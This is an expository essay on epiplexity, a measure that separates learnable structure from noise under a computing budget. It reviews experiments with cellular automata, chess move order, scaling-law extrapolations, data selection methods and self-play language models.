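The three rules are about equally short, and in each the first row determines the last. Under rule 15, the pattern just moves along the row, and the networks learned this quickly. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, their loss kept falling slowly as they used more computation.

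For rule 30, the only evidence of noise is that these networks failed to learn it. There is no theorem like the one for pseudorandom generators, and the networks could learn rule 30 when they had to predict only a few steps ahead.

### Inferring missing information

In another experiment, the networks received a row of 32 cells with the first h cells hidden, for h from 0 to 5. They had to predict the row after four steps of rule 30. Their loss eventually fell to h bits, which is the best possible, because the hidden cells could take 2^h equally likely values. The computation they needed grew exponentially with h, as if they were testing every possibility. Epiplexity also grew with h.

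The program that produced these data is very simple. It applies the rule and hides some cells, but never has to infer them. Similarly, a novelist can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, while the reader has to infer the murderer from the clues.

An easier version used sequences drawn from eight symbols. For each symbol, a table gave the probabilities of the next symbol, and the researchers hid these probabilities for h of the eight symbols. The network then saw a sequence of 512 symbols generated from the full table. It could look up the visible probabilities, but it had to estimate the hidden ones by counting what had followed each symbol so far. The measured epiplexity was higher at intermediate values of h, where the network needs both methods, than at h = 0, where looking up is enough, or h = 8, where counting is enough.

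Finzi and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that there is no general limit on how much longer the best fast model can be than the program that generated the data.

### When more computation reveals a simpler model

In these experiments, a larger computing budget usually revealed more structure, but it can also make a long model unnecessary. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row after 64 steps of rule 54. Some predicted the final row directly. Others, which they call looped, produced 16 rows in sequence, each four steps after the last. The researchers counted the extra rows in both the computing time and the code length.

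At small compute budgets, the direct models had the shorter two-part code, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Past a certain budget, the looped model had the shorter code, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply.

The likely explanation is that the looped model had learned to apply the rule itself repeatedly, which takes a short program but a lot of computation. The direct models couldn't do that much computation, so they probably learned the behavior of larger patterns, such as "gliders" that move along the row and collide. This explanation is an inference from the code lengths and from what others know about rule 54.

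Chess may be similar. A program that searches every possible continuation is short and plays perfectly, but it would take far too long to run. Fast programs such as AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, use networks with tens of millions of weights.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) argues that a risk model can learn about crises from simulated price movements because it has to discover the patterns within its own computing budget. If the model also gets the simulator's code, the epiplexity of those price movements can collapse.

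### The order of the data

By symmetry of information, the total Kolmogorov complexity of two strings is the same whichever we describe first, up to a small term. This can fail for time-bounded entropy. Suppose f is a one-way permutation of n-bit strings, meaning that it is easy to compute but hard to invert. If we encode a random x first, x takes n bits and f(x) then takes almost none, because we can compute it from x. If we encode f(x) first, it also takes about n bits, but no fast model can then reliably recover x. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any constant c, this order takes more than c log n extra bits once n is large enough.

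They looked for a similar effect in games from the chess site Lichess. One dataset listed the moves and then the final position, and the other gave the position first. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, but recovering the moves from the position is much harder. With enough computation, the position-first order had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. The difference disappeared at small compute budgets.

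They then fine-tuned networks with 10 million weights on two new tasks, using 50,000 examples of each. On difficult chess puzzles, the two orders gave about the same accuracy. On judging which side was ahead and by how much, with nine possible answers, the networks trained on the position-first order did significantly better, even though that order had the worse training loss.

### Text, chess and images

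Finzi and colleagues also compared web text, chess games and small greyscale images, using networks of up to 160 million weights and a budget of 6 × 10^18 operations. Each dataset had 5 billion tokens according to the main text and appendix, although a figure caption gives 1 billion. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess. The images had the most total information, but over 99% of it was random, mostly the exact brightness of individual pixels.

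To study larger datasets, they used published scaling laws, which predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. In these laws, the part of the loss due to limited data is (D0/D)^β after D training tokens, where D0 and β depend on the type of data. With unlimited computation, the prequential estimate for a dataset of n tokens approaches

S = β/(1 − β) × D0^β × n^(1−β),

in natural-logarithm units. For text, β is 0.285 and D0 is 1.49 billion. The table gives the results of this formula for a trillion tokens, converted to bits.

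| Data | Epiplexity, billions of bits | Time-bounded entropy, billions of bits | Share that is structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 2,660 | 3.3% |
| Images of 32 × 32 pixels | 5 | 3,330 | 0.15% |
| The same size, with learned image tokens | 14 | 4,800 | 0.3% |
| Video, with learned tokens | 7 | 1,660 | 0.4% |

Text has a low β, which means the loss keeps falling slowly as the network sees more data. Under the formula, this slow decline counts as a large amount of learning. The estimated structure also grows with the dataset, because better predictions over more tokens can make up for a model's extra length. Doubling the amount of text multiplies the epiplexity by about 1.64.

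These figures are extrapolations that assume the scaling laws continue to hold, and they may be too high because the prequential method tends to give high estimates. A network that could predict images by simulating the physics behind them might have a much shorter description, but Finzi and colleagues think this would take far more computation than is feasible.

### What the split depends on

To calculate epiplexity, we have to choose a time limit as well as a universal machine. Under rule 54, the amount of structure in the same data depended on the time limit. That is reasonable if we want to know what a particular learner can get out of the data, but it means the split between noise and structure isn't a property of the data alone.

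Epiplexity may also depend more on the choice of machine than Kolmogorov complexity does. Suppose one model takes 100 bits and leaves 1,000 bits of noise, while another takes 600 bits and leaves 501. The first has the shorter total, so the epiplexity is 100 bits. If another machine can express the second model in two fewer bits, the epiplexity rises to 598 bits, even though the shortest total falls by only one bit.

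The time limit solves one problem with sophistication. We no longer need to know which programs eventually halt, because we can stop each one when its time is up. If we know the source's probabilities, we could find the best model by checking every program up to a certain length, but in practice there are far too many programs to check, so we depend on estimates.

These estimates cover only one family of models, transformers trained by gradient descent. A fast program of perhaps 1,000 bits can print a million digits of π, but a transformer would probably treat them as noise. In the parity experiment by Shaw and colleagues, training also missed a solution thousands of times shorter than the one it found. Finzi and colleagues list their choice of architecture and training method, imperfect settings, and the small number of networks they could train as sources of error, but they expect these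 errors to be too small to reverse large differences between datasets.

The estimate can be too high or too low. A better search may find a short model that replaces a long one, as the looped model did, or a longer model that predicts what had looked like noise.

### Does more structure mean more useful data?

Epiplexity measures how much a network learns from data, whatever the subject. Finzi and colleagues hope that networks trained on data with more structure can apply more of what they learn to other tasks, but they stress that the measure doesn't guarantee this. For example, a network could learn a lot about chess openings that wouldn't help it translate French.

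Finzi and colleagues' own evidence on language models came from ADO, a method that chooses training text from the subjects where the loss is falling fastest. In an earlier experiment with a model of 1.3 billion weights, ADO had improved results on several tasks. Finzi and colleagues found that it had also selected data with higher epiplexity, but one comparison can't show that the higher epiplexity caused the improvement.

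Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) called the connection "largely untested" in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* and tested it more directly. Two of them had also worked on the original proposal. The team trained a separate model with 124 million weights on each of five kinds of text, including scientific papers, computer code and web pages, and then tested the models on seven tasks without further training. Epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy (p = 0.05), which is encouraging but rests on only five data points.

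They also built EpiSelect, a data selector that predicts which kinds of text will raise the epiplexity estimate most. The table shows average accuracy on ten tasks, over three training runs.

| Model size | No selection | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion weights | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

For the smaller model, the difference between EpiSelect and ADO is well within the variation between runs, but EpiSelect has a small lead for the larger one.

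Their results for artificial text are weaker evidence. They rewarded one language model for generating text that raised another model's epiplexity estimate. Training on this text raised the second model's average score on a set of language tasks from 73.9 to 76.7. But text from a generator that hadn't had this training raised the score to 76.0, and two other rewards gave 75.9 and 76.3. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the gain isn't specific to their reward. They also note that both methods maximize a convenient approximation, with no proof that this maximizes epiplexity itself.

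*PRECOCIAL* (October 2026), by a different group, made a broader comparison, covering 26 programs that generate artificial training data for language models. The researchers estimated the epiplexity of each program's data with a tiny network of 690,000 weights. They pretrained models on the data, trained them further on Wikipedia text and measured how well they predicted new text. Higher epiplexity went with better predictions. Its rank correlation with perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was −0.64. Time-bounded entropy was practically uncorrelated with perplexity (−0.08).

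This supports separating the two quantities. However, epiplexity was better at comparing different types of program than at ranking similar ones. In two of three automated searches for better programs, an intermediate program had higher epiplexity than the final one, even though the final one led to better predictions.

Indirect evidence also supports the claim that simple rules can generate useful data. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) trained language models first on patterns from cellular automata whose rules are small neural networks, then on ordinary text. The first stage made the later training faster and more effective, and worked better than a first stage of web text.

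### Versions that a network can maximize

Requential and prequential coding are too slow to guide every step of training. Zhang and Levin therefore proposed an approximation that takes one short calculation per batch. A fixed random network, which plays the part of the observer, turns each image into a list of features. A linear formula then uses these features to predict the output of a second network, the one being trained. The score is

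½ Σ log2(1 + η s²),

where the numbers s are the singular values of the formula's weight matrix, which measure its strength in different directions, and η is a constant. Training changes the second network to increase this score.

In *Compositional Objectives*, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) show that, for a given total strength, the score is highest when the strength is spread evenly over all directions. The score doesn't depend on what those directions represent. They construct two sets of outputs with identical scores, where one allows perfect classification and the other allows nothing better than chance.

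They also trained networks on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. One network used Zhang and Levin's score, with an observer that saw only partly masked images. Another used a new score that rewards outputs the observer can predict. Prediction from a common set of features reduced the error by 84% for the second network and 19% for the first. Yet the first recognized objects more accurately (7.0% compared with 3.3%). Both accuracies are low, and the results concern the approximation, not epiplexity as Finzi and colleagues define it. The results still show that a network can score well on predictability without becoming more useful.

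Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, replace the definition's single time limit with two limits, one on the number of weights and one on the computation used to make predictions. They apply the revised definition to language models that write their own exercises, solve them and check the answers.

Such systems often stop improving after a few rounds. In one earlier experiment, the model began to set trivial problems whose answer was just the input. By Liu and colleagues' measure, these exercises have little structure and little noise. Exercises that are far too hard also have little structure, because they look random to the model. Liu and colleagues conclude that both budgets should grow as the model improves, so that it can learn from harder exercises. A larger budget never lengthens the best two-part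 code, but it may lower the epiplexity, as with the looped model.

### Does this improve generalization bounds?

Epiplexity and generalization bounds serve different purposes, although the same number can appear in both. Qiu and colleagues use a network's requential code length in a bound, where a longer code increases the complexity penalty. Finzi and colleagues use requential code lengths to estimate epiplexity, where a higher value means that there was more to learn from the data.

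The two uses don't conflict, because a generalization bound compares models for a given dataset, while epiplexity compares datasets. When the data are given, we prefer the model with the shorter description, other things being equal. When comparing datasets, Su and colleagues suggest that we may want the one that makes the model least compressible.

Choosing data with more structure would therefore tend to loosen the bound, unless the training loss fell enough to compensate. The bound covers only new data from the same source, but the hoped-for benefit of high epiplexity is on other tasks.

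Epiplexity does distinguish the two earlier samples of 60,000 labels, one with randomly flipped labels and one with complicated rules, on which two networks had the same guarantee. Suppose that a fast program can apply either set of rules, and that no shorter model does better overall. The split, for the labels given the inputs, is then roughly:

| Source of the labels | Epiplexity, in bits | Time-bounded entropy, in bits |
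|---|---|---|
| Simple rule with random flips | 100 | 40,000 |
| Complicated rules, no flips | 40,000 | 0 |

Memorizing which labels were flipped doesn't help here, because the definition averages over fresh samples, in which different labels would be flipped. Estimating that average requires data the network hasn't trained on, whereas a bound based on description length uses only the training sample.
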